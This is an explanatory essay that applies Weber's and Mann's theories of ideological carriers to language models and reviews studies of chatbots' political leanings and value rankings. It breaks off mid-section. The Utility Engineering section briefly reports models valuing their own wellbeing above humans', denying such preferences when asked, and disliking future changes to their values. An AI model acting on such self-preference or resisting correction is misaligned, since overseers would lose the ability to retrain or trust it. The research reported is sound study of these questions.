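# Whether AI systems carry ideology on their own account or only as instruments of those who run them

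## What a carrier of ideology is, and what would make one autonomous

An ideology is a connected set of claims, held or spread by some group, about how the world is, what matters and who should rule. Liberalism and Marxism-Leninism, for example, spread through teachers, preachers, party activists and newspaper editors. Sociologists of power call such people carriers, meaning the groups or agents that hold an ideology, maintain it and pass it on.

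Large language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of the same work. They explain political disputes to people who ask, and they draft lessons, speeches and news copy. A model may be only an instrument, which transmits a message its user has chosen and does not itself affect the content. Or it may be, or could become, an autonomous carrier, whose message does not depend on the decision of whoever employs or runs it. Anyone worried about the ideas models spread can focus on the people who run them if models are instruments, but that is not enough if they are autonomous carriers.

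Sociologists had this argument about priests long before anyone had it about software, and their terms carry over fairly well.

### Ideological power and its human carriers

In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann divides social power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from controlling meaning, norms and ritual. People want an account of what their lives are for, need shared rules to deal with one another, and take part in ceremonies that tie them to a group. Whoever supplies these things can influence conduct in ways that wages and soldiers cannot. *Sources of power*, a University of Sussex teaching outline of Mann's model, defines ideological power as the social organisation of knowledge and meaning, and notes that it works mostly by diffused methods. Diffused power spreads through a population without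 anybody giving orders, as when people pick up a way of talking from their neighbours. Ideological power can also be authoritative, working through command and obedience, chiefly in religious institutions.

Mann also distinguishes two forms of ideological power, which differ largely in autonomy. Schroeder gives the standard examples in his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Mann. A transcendent ideology cuts across existing boundaries, as medieval Christendom did when it gave a politically divided Europe common norms. Immanent morale strengthens an existing organisation, as fascist belief did for the paramilitary groups that fought in the streets. Immanent morale is less autonomous because it serves a body that has other purposes.

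Schroeder concludes from this that an ideology can do nothing unless a network or organisation carries it. Mann applied this rule to the French Revolution. He granted that its ideas mattered enormously in France, but doubted that they changed as much abroad as historians suppose, because the available networks could not carry them very far and France then lost the war in 1815. How far a set of ideas spreads therefore depends on what carries it.

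The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) named a typical carrier for each of the great religions. According to Arthur Vidich's foreword to Sadri's *Max Weber's Sociology of Intellectuals* (1992), Confucianism's was the bureaucrat who organises the world, Hinduism's the magician who orders it, Buddhism's the wandering mendicant monk, Judaism's the wandering trader and Christianity's the travelling journeyman. Weber then asked whether these carriers create ideas independently or reflect the traditions of their class, and whether they lead movements in society or watch and follow.

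Karl Marx treated ideas as reflecting, to varying degrees, the economic and political interests of a ruling class, although he never doubted that ideas could influence what people think and do (Kalberg 2009, *La autonomía dinámica de las ideas y el origen de las religiones*). Karl Mannheim, a generation after Weber, took nearly the opposite view and defined the intellectual as someone free of the blindness that class and official doctrine impose.

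Sadri describes Weber's own position as a balance between two assumptions. One is that ideas have a "relative autonomy" from social and economic forces. The other, which Sadri calls reverse determination, concerns a religion's popularity rather than its origin. A prophet may say something new for religious reasons, and merchants, peasants or officials then adopt or ignore it according to what it does for them. Weber strongly rejected the view that a religion is merely a function of the class that carries it. He thought that a religion is shaped first of all by its own message and promise, and that the next generation often reinterprets the message to suit the needs of believers. In his best-known image for this, ideas set the track, like a railway switchman, and interests supply the motion.

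Kalberg reconstructs the clearest example of what Weber meant by ideas having a development of their own. In early religion, people blamed misfortune on spirits and responded with magic. But innocent people kept suffering, and sorcerers, prophets, priests and theologians kept trying to explain why. Over many centuries, their reasoning pushed religion from magic and ritual towards doctrines of salvation in another world. Economic and political interests helped or hindered this process throughout, but on Kalberg's reading they do not explain its direction.

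The autonomy of ideas does not imply the autonomy of their carriers. Kalberg defends the autonomy of ideas, and he says in the same article that ideas depend inherently on social carriers. A theological problem can have a logic that no prince controls, even when a prince completely controls the man who reads out the sermon. Whether AI systems carry ideology on their own account is a question about the autonomy of the carrier.

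Human carriers vary widely in this respect. Sadri remarks that intellectuals themselves produce the ideas hostile to their own class or to the class that pays them, which would be very odd if carriers only reflected their patrons. A creed may also conflict with the habits of its carriers. Weber regarded early Islam as a religion of warriors, but Sadri objects that its strict monotheism would have gone against warriors' usual preference for many gods.

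### How a language model is made, and who directs it

A language model starts as a very large network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and a program adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way. If it receives the opening of a pamphlet or a parody, it writes more of the same. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on chosen examples of good answers, and then on judgments by people (or, increasingly, other models) about which of two answers is better. Developers often use those judgments to train a separate reward model, which scores answers and can guide far more training than human raters could. After post-training,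 the numbers mostly stay fixed, and people direct the model with written instructions. The developer or a business places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation, and the user then types a request. Some models also run as agents, which act over many steps with tools, memory and messages to others, and may work for a long time between human instructions.

At least four kinds of operator can therefore direct a model. The developer chooses the training data, writes or commissions the examples and decides what the ratings should reward. The business that deploys the model, such as a bank or a newspaper, adds its own system prompt. The user asks the questions. A state may act through law and licensing, or may own or run the system itself. Where a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can continue the training and become a small-scale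 developer. These operators do not always want the same thing. Weber's carriers usually had one patron at a time, whereas three or four operators may influence a single chatbot answer, so the phrase "the operator's message" is often ambiguous.

### Five tests of an autonomous carrier

Weber's question becomes easier to put to a machine when it comes apart into properties that someone could check.

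The carrier should have *a stable stance*, meaning that its message favours the same side when someone rewords the question, changes the setting or asks again next month. For a language model, this means a stable leaning, which is a measurable tendency of its answers towards one side of political disputes. The stance need not be extreme, since centrism can be as stable as a revolutionary programme. But an ideology is a connected set of claims, so one reliable answer to one question is not much of a stance. The stance also has to hold across all of a model's conversations, and a popular model has a great many at once.

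*Commitment* means that the stance guides conduct. When Weber studied the economic ethics of religions, he looked for the practical impulses to action that a religion gave its followers, rather than the moral theories in theological handbooks. A handbook may condemn usury while the faithful lend at interest. For a model, the equivalent of the handbook is what it outputs when someone asks about its values. The equivalent of conduct is what it does during other tasks, including which outcomes it picks, which requests it turns down, and what an agent does when following the stance makes the task harder. A stance gives good evidence of commitment only if following it sometimes means giving up something else.

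Whether a carrier of ideology is autonomous depends mostly on its *independence* from the operator, which has two parts. A stance is independent in origin if the operator did not choose it, and independent in control if the operator cannot readily change it or shut it off. A stance can have one kind of independence without the other. If a developer never intended a leaning but can remove it with an afternoon's retraining, the leaning is independent only in origin. If a developer deliberately puts a principle into a model and later finds that nothing removes it, the principle is independent only in control. It is also disputed whether content inherited from other people can count as a carrier's own. Mann's history does offer an example of people losing control of something they made. Mann argues that particular combinations of ideological, economic and military power created the first states,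 and that these states then had "emergent" properties of their own that constrained everybody, including the people who had set them up.

Neither part of independence proves much alone. A printing press with a broken piece of type might drop the word "not" from a commandment in every copy. Nobody chose that message, but it is a defect, not a creed, because it is unconnected to anything else the press prints. Independence in control is also weak evidence if the operator has never tried to control the system.

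Independence also has to be defined relative to a particular operator. A chatbot that no user can talk out of its opinions looks independent to users, but its developer may have chosen all of those opinions and may revise them at any time. Such a chatbot is the developer's instrument, even though it resists users. Weber described a human parallel in what he called emissary prophecy, where a prophet brings a god's demands to the world. Believers experienced themselves as the god's instruments, not as free agents, and a king could find them very hard to direct for that reason.

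A message has *influence* when the people who meet it move towards its position or begin to accept its assumptions. A stance that never shifts a hearer has no social power, however stable and independent it may be. In Weber's account, a charismatic leader's power likewise rests on the recognition of followers, who may leave a chieftain who stops succeeding. If a campaign tells a model to persuade voters and the voters change their minds, the influence belongs to the campaign, and the result shows that the model is a strong instrument. For the model to have influence of its own, the effect would have to come from a latent slant, a leaning that appears in its answers although nobody asked for it in the prompt.

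*Reproduction* means that the ideas keep spreading without effort from anyone outside the carrier. A church can rely on its own people to spread its faith, but the spreading must continue without help from patrons and allies. For AI systems, all humans count as outsiders, so the ideas would have to pass from one model to another, or from a model to its successors, without a person choosing to send them.

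### The press, the preacher and the church

Three examples show how the tests sort cases. The first is a printing press, which prints what the printer sets. The second is a court preacher whom a prince hires to preach in support of the prince's policies, and who has a theological education, a salary and a family to feed. The third is a church that owns land, collects its own income, trains its own clergy and disciplines its own members. These are simplified types, like Weber's, and real presses, preachers and churches will be messier.

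| Test | Printing press | Hired court preacher | Independent church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable stance | None | Steady while the prince's line is steady | Steady over generations, with slow reinterpretation |
| Commitment | None | Holds until his post is at stake | Holds at some cost to members |
| Independence in origin | None | Partial, since his training came before his post | High as against any prince |
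| Independence in control | None | Low, since the prince can dismiss him | High, but not complete |
| Influence | Great reach for other people's messages | Real, mostly on the prince's behalf | Real, on its own behalf |
| Reproduction | Stops when the printer stops | Mostly stops with the salary | Trains its own successors |

The printing press is the easiest case. The same press can print a tract in the morning and the rebuttal in the afternoon. Presses were never quite neutral, since they made short, cheap texts profitable and so favoured people whose message fit in one. An instrument can therefore affect which messages do well without having a position of its own. The press had an enormous effect on history with no autonomy at all, so the reach of chatbots alone does not prove that they are ideological actors.

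A preacher whose sermons support his prince every week may or may not believe them, and his congregation can't tell which. A sincere royalist would preach the same words as a man who only needed the income. The difference appears when the prince converts, seizes monastery land, or demands a blessing for a war that the preacher's own books condemn. The sincere preacher then resigns or says something dangerous, while the other adapts his sermons. Mann relies on similar evidence for armies. States command their armed forces, but he takes military castes and coups as signs that these forces have some autonomy of power. Obedience when there is no conflict proves little either way. For a language model, the informative observations are therefore those in which an operator's instruction conflicts with the model's trained tendencies.

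Unlike the press, even an obedient preacher brings to the job material that the prince did not make and may not fully understand, because the prince did not write the scriptures or run the seminary. A sermon may therefore include a quotation that does the prince no good. Whether this counts as autonomy or only as friction depends on whether the prince can stop it. If he shows his disapproval and never hears that text again, he is still in control.

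The church does well on every test but fully meets none, because, on Weber's own account, its doctrine bends towards the needs of new classes of believers as they join. Mann found the same unevenness on a much larger scale. He credits religion with a transcendent role in ancient Mesopotamia and Greece, during the fall of the Roman Empire, and in medieval Europe. He thinks that in the long stretches between, religions mostly reproduced the existing structure of power and had less autonomous force. When critics complained that he treated ideology erratically, he replied that he did so on purpose, because ideological power is itself erratic.

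### Why autonomy comes in degrees and does not need a mind

Autonomy can vary by degree, as it has for churches in different centuries, so the five tests give an AI system a profile rather than a yes or a no. A hermit with firm beliefs has a stable stance, commitment and independence, but does not spread his ideology. A ministry of propaganda may have vast influence but depend wholly on the government that funds it. Stance and commitment determine whether a system has an ideology to carry, independence determines whether that ideology is its own, and influence and reproduction determine how much it matters to everyone else. A model that did well only on influence would be a powerful instrument, and it would remain an instrument however much influence it gained.

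People are not always autonomous carriers of ideology either. Weber described discipline as the exact execution of an order by people who have suspended all personal criticism, and he thought bureaucracy, its most rational product, neutrally served any power that knew how to use it. Although every clerk in a well-drilled censor's office thinks, the office carries ideology more as a printing press does than as a church does.

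This is also why a researcher could apply all five tests without settling whether language models are conscious, though that is a real question. The tests concern patterns in what a carrier does and what follows from it. Autonomy in the sociological sense requires only that no one else decides the carrier's message. This is much less demanding than autonomy in Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, which shaped Weber's outlook. Kant's autonomous agent governs itself by a law formulated "solely from within", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* puts it, and many bishops would not meet that ideal.

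One fair objection to stretching the idea of a carrier this far comes from Weber's method. Shortly before his death he wrote, in a passage that Sadri quotes, that sociology must proceed from the actions of separate individuals, and that he had become a sociologist mainly to exorcise collective concepts. By that standard, "the church" is shorthand for what many believers do, but a language model contains no believers whose actions it could stand for. Calling a model a carrier therefore extends Weber's concept in a way he might well have rejected. The extension seems defensible as long as the tests remain about conduct, but his findings about human carriers can't be assumed to apply to models.

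The other objection is that a carrier that feels nothing may be a weak one, since people may follow a creed partly because they sense that its preachers would suffer for it. Mann's critics say that he made ideological power too rational and neglected the heavy emotional commitment it involves, and in the preface to the 2012 edition of his book he concedes that they have a point. But the tests would show any such weakness as low influence, or as a stance that gives way at the first difficulty, so no one would have to look inside the machine to detect it.

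### The two positions

People who regard AI systems as instruments point out that developers select the text, commission the examples and decide what the ratings reward, while businesses and users write the instructions. A company can retrain a model or withdraw it. The model belongs to no class, earns no salary and has no children to raise in a faith, so it lacks the interests that tie Weber's carriers to their ideas. If its answers lean to one side, the lean comes from somebody's decisions or many authors' habits, just as a newspaper's slant comes from its owner and readers. On this view, talk of the machine's own ideology also does some harm, because it helps the people who made the decisions avoid responsibility for them.

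Those who think a model could be an autonomous carrier of ideology point out that people decide little of its conduct. No developer has read all of the training text. Raters judge answers a pair at a time, and nobody has to approve the general attitude those judgments add up to. The developer, the deploying business, the user and the state may want four different things, and the model may give an answer that none of them would have written. Models also produce far more text than their operators could read, so any tendencies they have operate mostly unsupervised. Holders of this view claim that a made thing can acquire tendencies its makers did not choose and cannot easily remove, as Mann says states did. They argue that if such tendencies are stable, guide what the system does, influence people and pass from system to system, it is no longer accurate to call the system an instrument, whoever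 paid for its training. This argument does not require that a model want anything.

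## Whether models have a stable political leaning

The first test of whether an AI system carries ideology on its own account is whether its political stance is stable. Most researchers who have tested chatbots on politics report that they lean left, but whether they found that lean stable depends a good deal on how they asked.

### How researchers measure a leaning

The easiest way to measure a model's political leaning is a forced-choice questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, a website launched in 2001, presents 62 propositions, and the respondent must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each. It converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10. One runs from left to right on economic questions, and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

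Researchers can also ask a model the kind of question a member of the public might type, let it answer in its own words, and have someone judge which side the answer favours. In a Stanford and Dartmouth study that Harrison (2025) describes, ordinary users judged the answers and overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models.

A newer method has the model vote on real parliamentary motions and compares its votes with those of the parties. Researchers get thousands of test items that they did not pick themselves, and the parties' votes show what left and right mean in that country.

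A well-known weakness of forced choice is that none of the options may fit what a model would say if free to write. One Compass proposition holds, roughly, that economic globalisation should serve people in general rather than corporations. A model free to write might answer that foreign investment has raised incomes in many poor countries, that large companies did much of the investing, and that some towns lost their industries. None of the four options fits that answer. The model's economic score moves left if it picks "agree" because the sentiment sounds decent, and right if it picks "disagree" because the proposition is too simple. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the site's unpublished scoring from 372 random sets of answers and found that only 18 propositions affect the economic score. Each moves it by 1.11 points on average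 between its extreme options, so a few arbitrary choices can shift a model's score noticeably.

A model's answer can still be one-sided when it responds in free text. In the example that Debevc and colleagues print for this proposition, the model simply agrees, on the grounds that globalisation has often benefited multinationals at the expense of local workers. But they also found that letting models write an answer first, then matching it to an option, systematically changed the scores.

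Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used questions that forced GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick one of two outcomes, and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) showed that leaving out a neutral option can greatly affect such results. Khan and colleagues compared the same 11 countries in pairs on two scales. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

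The ranking may still be real, because "no preference" is the answer any developer would want on such a question, and a model could give it every time and still favour someone when it has to choose. Forced choice measures how a model breaks a tie. That may matter in a task that requires a choice, but it is weak evidence of how one-sided the model's ordinary answers are.

### Open answers in the Washington Post's test

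In June 2026, the Washington Post tested the open-ended answers of the models behind six chatbots (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It used more than two dozen questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study, turned personalisation off and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Business Today gives the full breakdown for four of the six chatbots.

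| Chatbot | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude | 43% | 57% | None |
| Grok | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini | 7% | 93% | None |

DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, close to ChatGPT's share. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones. On *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, OpenAI's model gave an answer in favor of overturning the decision, while Google's and Anthropic's models presented both positions.

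ChatGPT's one right-only answer made up 3% of its total, which implies a set of only about thirty questions. Grok gave about two more left-only answers than right-only ones, and a different choice of questions could easily have closed that gap. The choice of questions is much less likely to explain ChatGPT's margin of about 24 to one.

The 30-word limit may also have pushed models to take a side, as a scale without a midpoint does, because an answer that short has little room for a second opinion. Anthropic made a similar objection, saying that Claude normally has more space to add context. The original study used the same instructions but asked for longer answers. Still, Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time, even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The limit therefore doesn't force a model to be one-sided, although it may show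 which side a model leaves out when space is short.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. The Post asked every question five times to check for consistency. An OpenAI model sorted the repeated answers, and its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. The shares of left and right arguments stayed roughly the same. This is decent evidence that the models would give a similar mix of answers if asked the same questions again, but it does not show how they would respond to different wording.

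### Single answers under rewording and translation

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would change their positions on 24 issues, most of them international. They asked about each issue directly in three phrasings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they added a short argument for the other side, added arguments for both sides, reversed the question (for example, from whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine was justified to whether it was unjustified), or translated the question into the language of the countries concerned. A separate model labelled the stance in each answer, and people who checked 60 of those labels found 58 correct.

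The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. In the other 98, at least one of these alterations changed it. Grok-3-mini was the steadiest, changing its stance on only five issues, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, changed on 19. GPT-5 first agreed that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, then reversed itself after a one-line counterargument.

Changing the language of the questions shifted the models' stances most. Among the seven models that could answer the translated questions, translation produced 30 changes on 18 issues (about 24% of possible cases), while opposing arguments produced 27 changes on all 24 issues (about 16%). The comparison slightly favours language, because in a dispute between two language communities Alali and colleagues counted a change if it appeared in either language. Even so, across seven such disputes, models switched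 sides between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o mini, for example, backed Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

A user in Athens and a user in Ankara might each find this model consistent, but its stance changes with the user's language and so does not hold across all of its conversations. Alali and colleagues suggest that a prompt in Turkish draws more heavily on the Turkish part of the training text, where Türkiye's case is the one usually made. If so, the model reproduces the views common in its users' own press.

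Some individual answers did stay the same. No alteration changed any model's view that Palestinians are oppressed, or that four Arab states were wrong to blockade Qatar in 2017. DeepSeek's model took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, and its answer changed only on Xinjiang, under two of the alterations. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave the same direct answer on all 24 issues, so a set of positions can also carry over from one model to the next.

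Model size seems to explain part of the difference. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) gave models five rewordings of the instruction to vote on Dutch and Norwegian motions, such as replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose". The small models Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Llama 2 7B changed their votes most often, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. The study included no large recent model, so its results are better evidence about weaker models than about current chatbots.

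### Averages over many answers

Chen and colleagues collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed the persuasive preambles, gave each model only the part that proposes action, and told it to vote for or against. Overall, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones in all three countries. Rewording the instruction changed individual votes but barely affected the overall pattern in the two countries where they tested this.

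Chen and colleagues placed models and parties on one map using scores that political scientists had given each party on two scales, one economic and one for social and cultural values. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's scores from its votes, then applied it to the AI models' votes. The results were less clear-cut than the agreement rates. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale, which runs from 0 to 10. They scored about 5 to 6 on the social scale, close to moderate Christian parties and far from the progressive parties at 1 to 2. In Norway they were near the progressive bloc, and in Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre. "Centre-left" is a fair summary of the economic scores, but in the Netherlands the models' social scores differed from those of the parties they voted with.

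Agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that tends to vote "for" whatever it sees will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, even if it has no political leaning. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each motion's text fixed and changing the party named as its sponsor. They then counted how often the vote changed compared with the same motion without a sponsor. Most models supported motions less when the supposed sponsor was a conservative or far-right party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. The smaller models were more erratic. Mistral-7B supported motions less when nearly any Norwegian party was named as the sponsor, whatever its politics.

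Debevc and colleagues tested the Political Compass unusually thoroughly, giving it to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, under 300 set-ups that varied the instructions, answer labels, option order and other details. Many published scores come from a handful of runs with one wording, and such scores can mislead. A model that always picks the first option in the standard order scores +4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian but reflects only the order of the options. A model that answers at random will average out at the centre, but a single run typically lands about two points away from it on the economic axis.

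For each score, Debevc and colleagues split the variation into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

C is the score and s is one set-up, meaning a particular language, wording and format. The first term is the model's uncertainty when the set-up stays fixed, and the second is how much the score varies when the set-up changes. Researchers often set the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero so that it gives the same answer every time. For the four largest models, Debevc and colleagues found that this mostly moves the uncertainty from the first term to the second. The answers to a repeated prompt stay the same, but small changes of wording affect them more. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of zero throughout, so only their reworded prompts show how steady the models are.

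Averaged over all these variations, most of the models still leaned towards the libertarian left. Changing the language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. When models were asked to play different political characters, changing the language usually did not change the order of the positions they took.

The answers to individual propositions show how strong the lean is. Debevc and colleagues counted how often a model's most likely answer pointed to the libertarian left, where answering at random would give 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored exactly 50% on both axes, so its position near the centre doesn't reflect a political leaning. The largest scored 71% on economic propositions and 70% on social ones, and the largest Qwen model scored 67% and 69%. When told to be a centrist, the largest Gemma model chose the strong options far less often (21% of the time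 on economic propositions, down from 61%), but 64% of its economic answers and 71% of its social ones still pointed to the libertarian left.

A model's overall leaning can be steady even when its individual answers are not. If each of 62 answers independently had a 70% chance of leaning left, the share of left answers would have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 62), or about six percentage points. An even split would be more than three standard deviations away, so almost every run would come out on the left. Real answers are not independent, since a change of language can shift many of them at once. The 70% could also come from a model that reliably answers left on some propositions and right on others. Both models would lean left overall, but only the second would be predictable on a given topic.

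### Three assumptions that failed

Khan and colleagues give the strongest reasons to doubt that models have a stable political leaning, although they tested cultural values rather than party politics. They argue that researchers who give surveys to models usually assume stability, extrapolability and steerability. In tests of five leading models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found that none of these holds in general.

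If a model has a stable leaning, changing a question's format without changing its meaning should not change the result. Khan and colleagues gave models 180 opinion-survey questions, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries. They also had models choose between job applicants' cover letters written in contrasting cultural tones. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on the preference for long-term over short-term attitudes, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Some preferences were therefore much steadier than others, and testing a single format would not have shown which.

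Extrapolability means that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on the rest. This matters for ideology because an ideology is a connected set of claims. Khan and colleagues had the models answer a values survey as if they were from each of 65 countries, and grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping barely better than chance. With most of the dimensions included, the match rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. But real survey answers from people showed much the same pattern, so the poor match is a reason to distrust small questionnaires and doesn't show that models are less coherent than people.

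Steerability means that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given culture would. With one published prompt, the distance between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between countries, and with a prompt optimised by a program it was still 1.94 times that average. Khan and colleagues describe the models' answers as erratic, so the poor imitation does not show that the models were holding to views of their own. In tests by Debevc and colleagues, larger models took on most political roles, but models given the role of an authoritarian left-winger usually came out left on economics and no more authoritarian than chance.

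Whether a model passes the stance test therefore depends on whether one looks at single answers or at the average over many. Most single answers fail, though a small group seems to stay the same under any rewording. For the larger models, the direction of the average passes. Its exact position fails because a score on the Compass changes with the language and format, so one run can't justify describing a model as, say, three points left of centre. Khan and colleagues' results are strong evidence against such precise claims, but much weaker evidence against a lean that persists across 300 set-ups or thousands of motions.

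There is less evidence on whether models' political leanings are stable over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and concluded that, except for Grok, they had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted. The tests above also gave the models no information about the user, whose politics may affect a model's answers.

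### Whether the leaning is a matter of facts

Models might seem to share a political leaning because they are accurate. If the evidence on a question favours what one party says, accurate models will sound partisan in the same way. The nine models that Alali and colleagues tested gave the same direct answer on 11 of the 24 issues, including whether the kafala system, which ties migrant workers in the Gulf to their employers, is abusive. The models may agree on that more because of the record of abuses than because of ideology.

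Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist behind the original questions, thinks this applies to only some questions. He told the Post that some have a known answer, but that answering most political ones means adding your values to the facts. Data alone can't settle whether a state should execute murderers. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both produced arguments against the death penalty, though Schaul notes that most Americans have supported it for decades.

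Some of the results are also hard to explain by facts alone. Gemini and ChatGPT presumably had access to much the same facts about *Citizens United*, and only one of them took a side. The facts about the Aegean islands are the same in Greek and in Turkish. DeepSeek's model and its rivals contradict each other about how China treats minorities, so at least one side is not following the evidence. The sponsor experiment is the most direct test, because changing the party named as a motion's sponsor does not make its text less accurate. A defender of the factual explanation could reply that the sponsor is evidence of how a government would carry out the motion, and people do read bills that way, but this reply relies on a judgment about which parties to trust.

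The results also depend on the test. Debevc and colleagues point out that the centre of the Compass does not match the average opinion of any public, and that its propositions have hardly changed since 2001. Some that once divided left from right may now be widely accepted, so a model could score as left-wing for repeating what most people in a country already think. That would be a serious flaw in a claim that the model is biased. It matters less to whether the model carries ideology, because a widely shared outlook can still be an ideology, and a model that repeats it in nearly every conversation is still passing it on.

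## Whether models hold values or only report them

The larger language models lean left on average, but a stance like that passes the commitment test only if it also guides what a model does in its other work. Most researchers who have studied this looked at value preferences, meaning regular patterns in which outcomes a model chooses over others. Few of their experiments concern party politics, but the results show how well a model's stated preferences predict its conduct.

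### Turning choices into a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out the method that several later studies follow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, to cancel out any effect of position, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. The 500 descriptions make 124,750 possible pairs, and a program picked the ones likely to be most informative. They tested 23 models this way.

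They then converted the choices into utilities, which are numbers for how strongly a model favours each outcome. A model's choice between two similar outcomes can vary from one attempt to the next. They therefore used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome a normal distribution of utilities instead of one fixed number. The probability that the AI model chooses x over y is then

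P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given number. Suppose two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each. The square root of the summed variances is 1, so the expression is Φ(1), and the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time. If the variances were 2 each, the square root would be 2, and the probability would fall to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

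The fitting finds a good ranking only if the model's preferences are consistent. A model might prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A, and no set of average utilities can reproduce such a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% for the largest models. More capable models also had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

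Other properties also strengthened with capability. The utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, came closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems in a meaningful sense and are not merely parroting opinions. However, nearly all of their evidence comes from asking models what they would prefer.

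### What the models ranked higher

To study political values, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between 150 proposals for American policy. They compared the results with simulated preferences for more than 30 politicians, and with party averages. An AI model, Llama 3.3, produced the simulated preferences by answering in each politician's name. The main difference among the models, politicians and party averages was between left and right, and the models were close together on that scale, consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. The comparison shows where the models stand relative to Llama's simulations, not the politicians' actual preferences.

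The results on human lives drew more attention. Mazeika and colleagues varied how many people from each country an outcome would save, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

"Utility Engineering" (2025) fitted models' preferences about lives in different countries to the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where U is the value a model places on N lives and a and b are constants for each country. Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate between their lives. The paper calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It adds that the same model may deny such a preference when asked outright.

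A mild preference can produce ratios as extreme as these if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. Suppose two countries have curves with the same slope of 0.2, and variances of 0.5 as in the earlier example. If the model picks the first country 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, the gap in utility is about 0.46. That equals 0.2 × ln 10, so the exchange rate is ten to one. The ranking may also depend on the lack of a neutral option, as Khan and colleagues' test of GPT-4o suggested.

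Mazeika and colleagues also looked at how models rank changes to their own values. They took a pair of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which it ranked them the other way round, and measured the utility the model assigned to that future. Larger models assigned lower utility to futures that reversed their stronger preferences. This is a stated dislike of being changed, but Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show present models actively resisting such changes.

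### How coherent the rankings are

A fixed list of statements may be too easy a test of coherence, because a value should extend to cases not on the list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each. To take an invented example, the weaker version might describe a treatment that eases a disease, and the stronger version a treatment that cures it. A model that prefers the weaker treatment to some unrelated outcome should also prefer the cure to that outcome.

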